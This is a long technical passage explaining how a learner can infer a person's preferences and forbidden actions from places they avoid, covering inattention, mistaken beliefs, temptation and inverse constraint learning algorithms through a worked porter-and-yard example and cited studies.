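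Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022), in *What Could Go Wrong*, showed similar trenches to 108 adults and to 36 children aged six and seven. Both groups predicted that the character would choose the shallower trench, and their confidence rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale for each unit of difference in depth. Both also expected the character to accept more danger for an object it liked more. But when participants saw which trench the character had jumped and had to judge how much it liked the object, each unit of depth raised the adults' rating by only 2.8 points. The children's ratings did not vary reliably with depth. The children may have misunderstood the question, which asked how the character felt about "this thing".

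These experiments leave open what the participants thought was bad about a deep trench. Both research teams give two formulas that fit their results. In one, danger is an extra cost $D(A)$ of the action itself:

$$U(A,S) = R(S) - C(A) - D(A)$$

In the other, the observer considers each possible outcome $S_i$, including a fall, and weights its reward by its probability:

$$U(A,S) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,R(S_i) - C(A)$$

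Only the second formula treats danger as a possible consequence, so the psychologists face the same question about their participants as the learner faces about the ledge. They could test whether participants think in terms of outcomes by adding a rope that makes a fall ten times less likely. If participants do think this way, they should see the jump as much less dangerous, even though the trench is just as deep.

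### Changes that separate the explanations

Giving the porter 5 points for using path B would not help to explain a return of −8, because it adds 5 to the total whether the porter dislikes the climb, the ground or the drop. Path B's share would rise from 1.8% to 73% in all three cases. Reducing a penalty by a known amount is useful when the learner knows everything except $r_X$, but the route's penalty is too large for the porter's choices to reveal it. Taking 9 points off the penalty for the wall would raise the likelihood ratio after ten crossings by path A from 1.003 to 420,000.

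To find out which part is responsible, the learner needs to remove one part and leave the others unchanged. A door in the wall would remove the climb, raising path B's share to 73% if the climb accounts for the 5 points and leaving it at 1.8% if the ground or the drop does. One crossing through the new door would favour the climb as the explanation by about 41 to 1. A railing tests the drop in the same way, provided that it doesn't also make the ledge more comfortable.

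The learner can also compare two places behind the same wall. If a porter climbs the wall and then chooses between X and a neighbouring patch, the climb takes the same effort for either choice, so that effort cancels out of the log-odds. The experiments with infants and snacks used the same principle by placing both goals within equal reach.

Watching people who discount the future differently helps to separate a place's later consequences from its own unpleasantness. Suppose crossing X leads to a loss of 10 points three steps later. On reaching X, a porter with a discount factor of 0.9 per step counts this as a loss of 7.3 points, and one with a factor of 0.5 counts it as 1.25. If the ground at X is itself unpleasant, both porters feel it on arrival, so discounting doesn't change how much it counts at that point.

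Sometimes everyday behavior varies enough that no experiment is needed. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that learned from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers start and finish in different places, so a road that is a long detour for one is on the direct route for another. If even the drivers for whom it is convenient avoid it, inconvenience and irrelevance are poor explanations. But if a dangerous drop is beside the road on every trip, different starting points can't show whether drivers are avoiding the road or the drop. The learner would also need trips from before and after someone put up a barrier, or drivers who differ in how likely they are to go over the edge.

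## Options never considered and mistaken beliefs

A porter who has never noticed the turning onto path B takes path A every time, whatever X is like, and so does a porter who wrongly believes that X is a bog. Their tapes can look just like those of a porter who knows X and dislikes it, and putting up a railing or cutting a door in a wall would change nothing.

A learner can rarely rule these explanations out from the tapes, but it can assign them a probability. That probability limits how much the learner can infer from the crossings, however many it sees.

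### Why more crossings stop helping

Let $q$ be the probability that something lasting rules out every visit to X. Perhaps the porter never noticed path B, or there is a locked gate on it, out of view of the camera. Assume for now that $q$ is the same whether X is bad or harmless. If the obstacle exists, the porter is certain to stay off X. If it doesn't, the chance of $N$ trips without a visit is $(1-p)^N$, as before. The likelihood ratio becomes

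$$\frac{q + (1-q)(1-p_b)^N}{q + (1-q)(1-p_0)^N} \le \frac{1}{q}$$

The numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the denominator can't fall below $q$. With $q = 0.1$, the ratio therefore can't exceed 10. After ten crossings by path A, it is about 8.5, compared with 420,000 for the learner that ignored obstacles. A 1% belief that X is bad rises only to about 8%. The learner should now be 93% sure that there is an obstacle.

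A smaller $q$ still lowers the ratio substantially. If $q$ is 1%, the ratio after ten crossings is 84 and the belief is 46%. Even a one-in-a-million chance of an obstacle lowers the ratio from 420,000 to 280,000.

Inattention does much less damage if it comes and goes. Suppose the porter knows about path B but fails to think of it on 10% of trips, at random. Each crossing then gives the porter another chance to choose path B, so evidence keeps accumulating.

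| Crossings, all by path A | Ratio if the porter always considers path B | Ratio with a 10% lapse on each trip | Ratio with a 10% chance of a lasting obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 650 | 197 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 420,000 | 39,000 | 8.5 |
| 100 | about $10^{56}$ | about $10^{46}$ | 2.5 |

After one crossing, the two kinds of inattention lead to the same conclusion about X. After ten, a learner that correctly assumes random lapses can be 99.7% sure that X is bad, while one that must allow for a lasting obstacle still thinks X is probably harmless. A learner that knows only how often porters overlook path B on average can't tell which column to use.

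The last column also goes down after the fifth crossing. A porter with $r_X = -5$ should still take path B on 1.8% of trips, so a hundred trips without a single visit begin to look too consistent for mere dislike, and an obstacle explains them better. (If $r_X = -20$, this would take many millions of crossings, and the ratio would stay near 10 until then.)

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They took error rates from experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and, by their estimate, an innocent one 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased this way, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence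 than three. They connect this with an old rule of Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges found him guilty.

If the porter takes path A nine times and path B once, the single crossing of X proves that the porter knows path B and can use it. The ratio is then about 2,800, and the learner can be 97% sure that X is bad. This is much stronger evidence against X than if the porter had always avoided it.

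So far $q$ has been the same for good and bad patches. That is doubtful for locked gates, because people lock gates for reasons. Suppose half of all bad patches and 5% of harmless ones are locked. After ten crossings by path A the ratio is 18, and with more crossings it settles at 10, the ratio of the two rates. By then the porter's behaviour shows only that the way is shut, and the learner's evidence about X comes from someone's decision to lock the gate. A porter's inattention can also depend on how bad X is, since someone who hated X in the first week may not have considered path B since.

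### Commuters who overlooked a better route

A strike on the London Underground provides a rough estimate of $q$ for real people. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) tracked commuters through their electronic payment cards. On 5 and 6 February 2014, the strike closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many people had to find another way to work. Two days later, all the stations were open again.

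Among the commuters were 6,946 who had travelled between the same two stations on all ten working days before the strike. Some of those whom the strike pushed off their usual journey never went back to it, even though a learner would naturally have taken their ten identical journeys as a sign that they preferred that route to the others. A week after the strike, the share using different stations was 5.4 percentage points higher among the commuters who had been pushed off their usual journey than among those who had kept to theirs throughout. Other ways of identifying the affected commuters gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points, which Larcom and colleagues think are too low because these methods count some affected people as unaffected.

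The better route had already been available. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that many people didn't know how close together some stations were. In the published version of the study, Larcom and colleagues conclude that the effort of searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

If one porter in twenty has a blind spot like this, the ratio for path B can't exceed 20, and ten crossings raise the probability that X is bad from 1% to about 15%. The true $q$ could easily be higher, because the study counts only people who liked the new route enough to keep it, and others may have overlooked a route that turned out to be no better. It could also be lower, because a yard with two paths is much easier to learn than the Underground.

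### What happens when the learner assumes the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied learners that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Their opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught the eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that this person likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

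Freedman and colleagues tested the effect in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and varying amounts of lava along the way. A simulated person chose the best route from one random set of routes, and the robot inferred the person's reward as if the choice had come from another set. The researchers measured *regret*, the true reward that the robot lost by reasoning from the wrong set rather than the right one, so regret is negative when the mistake helped.

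| Did the person have the best route available? | How the robot's assumed set differed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It left out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | It added options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | It did both | −0.001 |
| No | It added options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | It did both | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that the first two averages must be exact opposites. Suppose X is bad, so the porter takes path A whether or not they consider path B. If the porter considered only path A but the learner assumes they considered both, the learner becomes confident that X is bad, which is correct but not justified by the evidence. If the porter considered both paths but the learner assumes they considered only path A, the learner misses the evidence that the porter rejected path B. The learner's gain in the first case equals its loss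 in the second, so the average regret is zero if the two cases are equally likely.

The proof requires the person to make the same choice from either set. If X is harmless, this condition fails, because a perfectly rational porter who noticed path B would take it. The harm from the wrong assumption is then not offset by a matching case in which the assumption happens to help. This case matters most for a state nobody visits.

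The last row is the worst because the learner can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the porter dislikes mud and knows of two routes, path A with 2 metres of mud and an old road with 10. The porter sensibly takes path A. The learner's model omits the old road but includes a dry path that the porter has missed, so the porter appears to have chosen the muddier of two routes. If each metre of mud is worth either −1 or +1 to the porter and the routes are otherwise equal, one crossing favours a love of mud by about 7 to 1. If the learner had compared path A with the old road instead, the same crossing would have favoured a dislike of mud by about 3,000 to 1.

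The average regret of 2.06 for such cases comes from a few very bad results among 24 trials. The worst regret was 24.7, but the median in every row was zero, so choosing the wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are also a poor model of what people overlook, so in a fifth grid they gave the simulated person a more natural bias. People tend to assume that a task with a goal must end at the goal, so the simulated person considered only routes that did, all of which went through lava. The robot assumed that the person could also have avoided the lava by staying away from the goal. Its estimate of the reward was badly off, with a regret of 0.666, and the robot was also less certain than the evidence warranted. This is only one hand-made example, but the robot's mistake about the person's options was small and easy to make.

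Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should lean towards assuming a large choice set, because reversals happen only when the assumed set leaves out some of the person's real options. This is a reasonable way to guard against the mud mistake, but it doesn't help with a porter who has missed path B, since adding path B to the assumed set is what makes ten ordinary crossings look like dislike. In that case the learner does better to consider both sets and weight them by their probabilities. The formula with $q$ does this, with path A alone as one set and both paths as the other.

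### When choices prove that someone noticed

Economists have asked whether choices alone can reveal what a person paid attention to. Without some assumption they can't, because one can always say that the person noticed only the thing they chose. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, add a mild one. If someone isn't paying attention to an option, taking it away doesn't change which other options they consider. Writing $\Gamma(S)$ for the options that a person considers when the set $S$ is available, this means

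$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus y) \quad \text{whenever } y \notin \Gamma(S)$$

Suppose the yard also has a third path, C, through the loading bay. With all three paths open, the porter takes path A. One day path B is closed, and the porter takes path C, although path A is still open. Closing a path that the porter had ignored couldn't have caused this switch. So the porter must have been considering path B when choosing path A, and must prefer path A to it.

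A porter who prefers C to A and A to B, but looks only at the first two open paths, would behave like this. With all three open, the porter considers A and B and takes A. With B closed, the porter considers A and C and takes C. But the learner can't be sure that C is the favourite, because the porter may prefer A to both of the others and fail to notice it when only A and C are open. Masatlioglu and colleagues count a preference as revealed only if it holds in every explanation that fits the choices. Here, every such explanation has the porter preferring A to B.

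In another of their examples, this method shows that a customer prefers product X to product Y despite never buying X when Y is in stock, which seems to suggest the opposite. A shop displays four products in two aisles, and the customer looks only in the first. X is in the second aisle whenever Y is in stock. With all four in stock, the customer buys a third product, Z. When Y runs out, X moves to the first aisle and the customer switches to it. When Z runs out too, the customer switches to the fourth product. The first switch shows that the customer prefers Z to Y, and the second that they prefer X to Z, so they prefer X to Y.

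The assumption about attention can fail in a real yard. If the open gate of path B hides the entrance to path C, closing path B reveals path C even to a porter who never considered B. The learner would then wrongly conclude that the porter had considered B and rejected it.

A more basic limitation is that the method works only when someone's choice changes. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that if someone's choices are perfectly consistent, there is no way to tell whether they considered everything or only what they chose. In the original yard, the porter takes path A even when path B is closed, so we can't tell whether the porter ever considered path B.

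### Attention as a probability

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, use how often people choose each option, which can reveal more. In their model, a person notices each option $a$ with its own probability $\gamma(a)$, afresh on each occasion, and takes the best of the ones noticed. The probability of choosing $a$ is therefore

$$P(a) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \text{ better than } a} \big(1 - \gamma(b)\big)$$

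A person who notices none of the options takes some default, such as leaving the shop. Suppose the porter's default is to leave the parcel at the gate, and the tapes show the porter taking path A on 72% of occasions, taking path B on 20% and leaving the parcel at the gate on 8%. Two very different porters could produce these figures.

| | Notices path A | Notices path B | Share of path A if path B closes |
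|---|---|---|---|
| Porter who prefers path B | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Porter who prefers path A | 72% | 71% | 72% |

Under the Boltzmann model, the two shares would imply that path B is worse than path A by 1.3 points, which is wrong for the first porter. Closing path B for a while would show which path the porter prefers. An option is chosen less often when a better one is available, so if the share of path A rises when B closes, the porter prefers B.

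The learner can also measure attention directly from how often the porter chooses nothing. It needs a third path and must watch the porter with each pair of paths open. Write $P_0(a,b)$ for the share of abandoned parcels when only $a$ and $b$ are open. The formula in the working-paper version of the study by Manzini and Mariotti is

$$\gamma(a) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{P_0(a,b)\,P_0(a,c)}{P_0(b,c)}}$$

If the first porter notices path C half the time, 8% of parcels are abandoned when A and B are open, 5% when A and C are open, and 40% when B and C are open. Substituting these shares gives 90% for path A and 20% for path B, which are the correct values.

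This works only if the porter sometimes gives up. If the porter must deliver every parcel, and looks again until a path comes to mind, how often the porter takes each of two paths no longer reveals which one the porter prefers. Manzini and Mariotti also assume that attention to each option stays the same when other options are added or removed. They prove that without this assumption, any preference can fit any set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

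Their main result assumes that every option has some chance of being noticed and chosen, so it does not cover a path that nobody ever takes, such as path B for the porter who has never noticed it. The result describes random lapses well, but a learner that had seen enough crossings could deal with those anyway.

One remedy is to tell the porter about path B. If the porter still takes path A on ten separate occasions, ignorance no longer explains the choice. But telling people about an option can also change how they weigh its features. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, ran an experiment in which participants reacted much more to some features of an option than to others. Reminding them of the value of a desirable feature greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew that value. A porter who has just heard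 how quick path B is may give its speed too much weight for a while, so it would be better to show the porter both paths on a plan.

Other researchers include attention in the inference itself. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice. Ice carries no penalty in itself, but 40% of the time it makes the car slip sideways, and the car may then hit something. An ordinary learning algorithm, which treated the driver as seeing everything, was fitted to 100 drives. It could give ice its own reward and adjust the driver's randomness and discounting, but it still couldn't reproduce the drives. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed one and largely avoided the other.

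That failure is useful because it is evidence that the learner's model is wrong. The porter's crossings provide no such evidence, because a reward of −5 for X predicts ten trips by path A almost perfectly, even if the porter has never heard of path B.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated a driver's biases from behaviour, both in this small world and in traffic scenes from real recordings, where about 12 minutes of driving was enough. However, the drivers were all simulated, and the learner already knew their rewards. The yard example requires learning the reward and the attention together, which is still to be done.

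### Avoiding a place because of a mistake about it

Even a porter who has compared both paths may be wrong about one of them. Suppose the porter thinks there is a 50% chance that X hides a bog that would take away 10 points, but the ground is actually firm. The expected loss is 5 points, as it was on the ledge, so the porter behaves exactly as if $r_X$ were −5. The porter is genuinely avoiding X, but the learner can measure only the reward that the porter *expects* there.

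Mistaken beliefs also limit how strong the evidence can be. Suppose all porters recognize bad ground, but 10% wrongly believe that harmless ground is bad. The ratio is then 10 after ten crossings by path A and still 10 after a hundred, because a porter who is wrong about a harmless patch behaves just like one who is right about a bad patch.

Pointing out path B would not correct this porter's mistaken belief about X, but walking over X once probably would, so it matters when a visit happened. A porter who takes path A nine times after visiting X does so knowing what X is like, but if the visit came last, the nine earlier crossings may all reflect the mistaken belief.

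In some cases a mistake reverses the meaning of a non-visit. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers someone's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, a person takes a long way round a small town, passes a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. A learner that assumes the person had full knowledge would not infer that they like noodles. But if the person probably believed the shop was open, the detour is good evidence that they wanted noodles most. If they knew it was closed, the walk reveals nothing about whether they like noodles.

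People readily think of such explanations. Evans and colleagues asked one group to explain this walk and another to explain why someone had gone to a doughnut shop when a nearer one was open. A common answer in the first group was that the person had expected the noodle shop to be open, and a common answer in the second was that the person didn't know about the nearer shop. The learner and the human judges agreed on the three most likely types of explanation for each walk.

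Inferring preferences from avoidance is harder when the person is still learning what the world is like. A new porter might avoid X for years after one wet day there. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose choices improve with experience, either because they converge to Boltzmann-rational behaviour or because their average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. It proves that an observer can recover their preferences in some settings and that no such guarantee is possible in others. The positive results still assume that people improve, and some of the Underground commuters had apparently stopped looking for anything better.

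### Avoiding a place because it is tempting

Another explanation for the long walk to the vegetarian café involves no mistake. The direct route goes past a doughnut shop, and the person may not trust themselves to pass it without going in.

Evans and colleagues model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. Someone who discounts this way may take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow but prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30, because their preferences change as the reward gets closer. In this model, *naive* people don't foresee the change, so they set off for the café and end up with a doughnut, while *sophisticated* people foresee it and go the long way round.

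Suppose there is a doughnut stall at X, and eating there gives the porter 24 points of pleasure immediately and 40 points of regret one step later. With $k = 1$, the porter at the stall values the doughnut at $24 - 40/2 = 4$ and eats it. Two steps earlier, at the gate, the porter values the same doughnut at $24/3 - 40/4 = -2$. Path A is only one point worse than path B, so a sophisticated porter takes path A to avoid the stall.

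The porter here avoids a place that offers a large immediate reward, and there is nothing wrong with the ground itself. A robot with no appetite could cross X and save a point every time. If it learns that X is bad, it will take a needless detour. If it learns from a naive porter, who visits the stall every day, it may start bringing doughnuts to someone who would rather not have them.

Temptation can also make a person choose one thing more often while preferring another. Evans and colleagues gave their learner data on three meals eaten by the same person, two at a doughnut shop and one, after a detour, at the vegetarian café. The learner inferred a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a random error.

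Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed that the person preferred the café. This is weak support for the learner's answer because, with a margin of 7 points on either side, it is barely distinguishable from an even split. It does show that many people don't equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. Another test provides stronger evidence: 120 people who knew that the person had accurate information and usually went to the café rated resisting temptation as the best explanation for the detour.

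### Better predictions don't settle it

Letting the learner choose whichever of these models predicts behaviour best may not work, as Steinhardt and Evans explain in a post on the AI Alignment Forum about learning from people when the learner's model of them is wrong. They warn that if a learner wrongly believes an action was possible, it may infer that the person strongly values *not* taking it. If it overestimates what the person knew, it may mistake their failure to reach an outcome for indifference to it.

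In one of their simulations, a person has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work. The effort carries a 1-point penalty whenever they do it, and finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes rational choice with random errors is very confident that the person doesn't care about the work. When the person finishes it on the last day, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to chance. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes so confident, because it can explain the six days of inaction as procrastination.

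Predictive accuracy often fails to reveal this kind of error. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behavior correctly on 99% of the days. A learner that correctly infers the goal but gets some details of the plan wrong could easily score lower.

More varied data helped with unreachable places and costly routes, but it can't fully solve this problem either. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but it may still be false. The same could be true of a porter who avoids X in every yard and in all weather because of a phobia they would gladly be rid of.

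Steinhardt and Evans mention the possibility of giving more weight to choices that people have thought about, taken advice on or tried out first. Ten crossings on a busy morning involve very little of that. The learner could infer much more about X from a porter who had walked both paths, compared them and then settled on path A. Turning this weighting into a reliable algorithm is still an open problem.

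## Algorithms that turn avoidance into prohibitions

The designers of most working algorithms set these doubts aside and assume a porter who knows the yard, compares every path and pursues a reward that the learner already knows. The learner then only has to infer which places or actions are off limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this problem, also called *inverse constraint learning*, as inferring from demonstrations the constraints that an expert implicitly respects. The learner first works out what the porter would do if nothing were off limits, then forbids the rewarding behaviour that the porter avoided.

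A constraint is stricter than a penalty. A robot that estimates $r_X = -5$ will still cross X to save 6 points, but a robot with a constraint on X won't cross it however many points that would save. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to avoid collisions absolutely, not just be penalized for them. With a constraint, the learner also doesn't have to estimate how bad X is. The best-fitting reward for a reachable patch that nobody visits is minus infinity, and a constraint takes that value literally, so the robot treats a muddy patch that the porter mildly dislikes the same way as a mineshaft.

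### The constraint that explains the most

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator. Their learner has a *nominal model*, which describes the yard and the reward but leaves out the unknown constraints. Adding a constraint $C$ removes every path that breaks it and shares out the probability among the rest. Each remaining path $\xi$ then has probability

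$$P_C(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the return, with $\beta$ folded into it, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over the paths that remain.

The returns of the demonstrated paths are fixed, so the learner can make the demonstrations more probable only by shrinking $Z(C)$. Suppose that the nominal model gives a total probability of $p$ to the paths that $C$ would remove, and that the porter took none of them. Adding $C$ makes $N$ independent demonstrations more probable by a factor of

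$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^N$$

This is the likelihood ratio for missing visits, with $p_b = 0$. For ten crossings by path A, it is about 505,000. The best constraint is the one that removes the most expected behaviour without removing anything the porter did. A single crossing of X would therefore rule out a constraint on X, even after 10,000 crossings by path A. Scobee and Sastry hope to relax this requirement, since real recordings may include occasional lapses.

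Their algorithm adds one constraint at a time:

1. For every state, action and feature of the ground, calculate the share of paths that would include it at least once.
2. Set aside everything that appears in the demonstrations.
3. Forbid whichever remaining item has the largest share.
4. Recalculate the shares with the new constraint in place, and repeat.

Suppose the porter never enters three places, X, Y and Z. X and Y are next to each other on the same shortcut, so nearly every trip through Y would also go through X. Z is on a different route.

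| Place | Expected share of trips at first | After forbidding X | After forbidding X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Y | 55% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Z | 20% | 50% | 0% |

The learner forbids X and then Z. It doesn't forbid Y, which looked suspicious at first, because almost all of the trips that would have crossed Y are already ruled out. Finding the best combination of constraints is computationally very hard, so choosing them one at a time is a standard shortcut. Scobee and Sastry prove that the constraints this method picks always account for at least 63% as much expected behaviour as the best set of the same size.

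The learner also needs a stopping rule. Scobee and Sastry use the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the paths in the recordings. The learner stops when the next constraint would reduce this divergence by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. In a world without chance, forbidding something that the current model expects on a share $p$ of trips reduces the divergence by $-\log(1-p)$. A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a share of about 9.5%, so the learner in the example stops before forbidding Y.

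They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, but the strength of the evidence does. Suppose the model expects the porter to enter a place on 5% of trips, and the porter hasn't done so in a thousand. The ratio in favour of a constraint is about $10^{22}$, yet the learner never flags the place because 5% is below the threshold. A place with an expected share of 10% passes the threshold after five trips without a visit, when the ratio is only 1.7.

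### An unlikely move and an obstacle on the floor

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm in a simulated 9-by-9 grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner and heads for the bottom-right. It can move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally, and its reward favours short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the learner identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden move and forbidden squares. But it missed another forbidden move, the diagonal one up and to the left. An agent heading right would hardly ever make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence that it was forbidden.

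The gap matters if a robot reuses the constraints for another task. On a trip from the bottom-right corner to the top-left, the forbidden diagonal would be the obvious move at every step.

Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations produced more false alarms. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the recordings closely, but many of its constraints were false.

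Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor, which they divided into one-foot squares. They had already fitted the nominal reward to people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The learner correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered because the constraints it had already added made those squares unlikely to be visited. It also flagged three empty squares. A lower threshold would have caught the missed squares, at the risk of flagging more empty ones.

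This test is favourable because the learner had data on how people walk when nothing is in the way. In most yards nobody has a recording from before the obstacle appeared, so the learner has to rely on a generic assumption, such as that people prefer short paths.

The algorithm also doesn't distinguish prohibitions from physical limits. Scobee and Sastry describe a model of driving that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below 4 m/s² because of its engine, and both count as constraints. If the nominal model leaves out the fence round X, the learner will flag X just as it would flag a bog, and the robot will keep avoiding X after the fence comes down, even though the ground there is good.

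### Forbidding everything unseen

If the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations always fits them best. Each extra prohibition removes some expected behaviour and no observed behaviour, so it can never lower the likelihood of the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry call this the trivial solution.

Suppose that, in the yard with 1,000 equally good patches, the porter puts parcels on ten different patches in ten trips. Forbidding the other 990 makes the recordings $10^{20}$ times more probable, even though every patch is harmless. This ratio is no evidence for the prohibition, because the learner chose the ten permitted patches after seeing where the parcels went. If only ten patches had been available all along, the porter would usually have used some of them more than once, and ten random trips would have landed on ten different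 patches only about once in 2,750 times.

Scobee and Sastry suggest three ways to avoid the trivial solution. The learner can choose from a library of plausible prohibitions, incur a penalty for each prohibition, or add prohibitions one at a time and stop early, as their own algorithm does. With a threshold of 0.1, that algorithm would forbid none of the 1,000 patches, because it predicts that the porter will use each one on only 0.1% of trips. All three methods favour some prohibitions over others before the learner has seen any recordings, so they serve the same purpose as the prior did in estimating $r_X$.

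### Cheaper routes that nobody took

Chou and colleagues use a stricter kind of inference, without probabilities. They assume that the demonstrator has found the most efficient path that breaks no rules. Any more efficient path that respects the known limits, such as the demonstrator's top speed and the required start and end points, must therefore break an unknown rule.

A porter takes path A and loses 4 points, although path B would lose only 3 if it were safe. If path B crosses three squares that nobody has visited, the learner can infer that at least one of them is off limits, but not which. A recording of the porter walking over two of those squares on another errand would show that the third is off limits.

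The algorithm samples paths that score better than the demonstrated one. It starts from one such path, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it is possible and still scores better than the demonstration, and repeats. It then looks for a map that marks every demonstrated square as safe and at least one square on each better-scoring path as unsafe. To test whether a square is certainly unsafe, it marks that square as safe and checks whether any map still meets these conditions.

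In one example, Chou and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. There are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible maps.

| Demonstrations | Maps that fit the demonstrations | Maps that also explain the untaken cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Four demonstrations leave eight squares unvisited, so 256 maps remain possible. The untaken paths prove that six of these squares are unsafe, and that at least one of the other two is. No further task could distinguish the three remaining maps, because every path that improves on the demonstrator's and crosses one of the two doubtful squares also crosses the other. One of the three maps marks all eight unvisited squares as unsafe, and the inference can never eliminate it because only a visit can prove that a square is safe.

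These conclusions are certain only if the porter is optimal. A porter with $\beta = 1$ takes path A on 27% of crossings even if X is harmless, and one such crossing would lead the algorithm to forbid path B. Chou and colleagues allow for demonstrations that cost up to $1+\delta$ times as much as the best path. They count a path as unsafe only if the demonstration costs more than $1+\delta$ times as much as that path. If the porter's path may cost up to 50% more than the best one, path A's cost of 4 proves only that paths costing less than 2.67 are unsafe, and the learner can infer nothing about path B. For recordings of people steering a simulated car, they treated paths with costs at least 10% below the recording's as certainly unsafe and gave paths with higher costs a lower probability of being unsafe. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

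### Only the edge of a region

Even with perfect demonstrations, the learner can't be certain about the inside of an unsafe region. Suppose the recordings show the porter's position once per step, and no step is longer than $\Delta x$. Chou and colleagues prove that the learner can then be certain a state is unsafe only if it is within $\Delta x$ of the region's edge.

The learner can identify one state as the reason an otherwise better path is unsafe only if it has established that every other state on that path is safe. The states just before and after it must then be outside the unsafe region. Since the porter moves at most $\Delta x$ in one step, the state between them is at most $\Delta x$ from the region's edge. A path that goes deeper has several unknown states in a row, and any of them could be the one that breaks the rule.

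If X is a round bog with a 5-metre radius and each step covers a metre, only the outermost metre can be certain, which is 36% of the bog's area. With 10-centimetre steps, the figure is 4%. As the steps get shorter, the certain part shrinks to the edge. The porter's behaviour doesn't rule out a firm island in the middle.

The learner may not discover all of this outer shell. Along a straight side of an unsafe region, stepping one square in and back out never shortens a path, so a porter who minimizes distance gives no proof that the squares there are unsafe. To fill in the rest, Chou and colleagues add a preference for smooth maps, in which neighbouring squares tend to be alike. This worked well in their simulations, where the unsafe regions were solid shapes. The same preference would wrongly forbid the island, which would matter to a drone looking for somewhere to land but not to a robot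 that has to wade through the bog to get there.

A rule about a feature of the ground can be much easier to learn than a map. In another simulation, a vehicle had to avoid slopes steeper than 0.05. Chou and colleagues recovered that limit from one safe trip, measuring slopes in steps of 0.005. The learner could then apply the limit to hills the vehicle had never visited, because it had been given slope as the relevant feature.

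### Learning from several tasks

Collecting trips with different purposes is another way to avoid forbidding harmless ground. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat constraint learning as a game between two programs. A policy program looks for the behaviour with the highest reward that respects the current constraint. A constraint program then looks for the constraint that this behaviour breaks most and the expert's behaviour breaks least:

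$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{k} \left[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi^E_k, c)\right]$$

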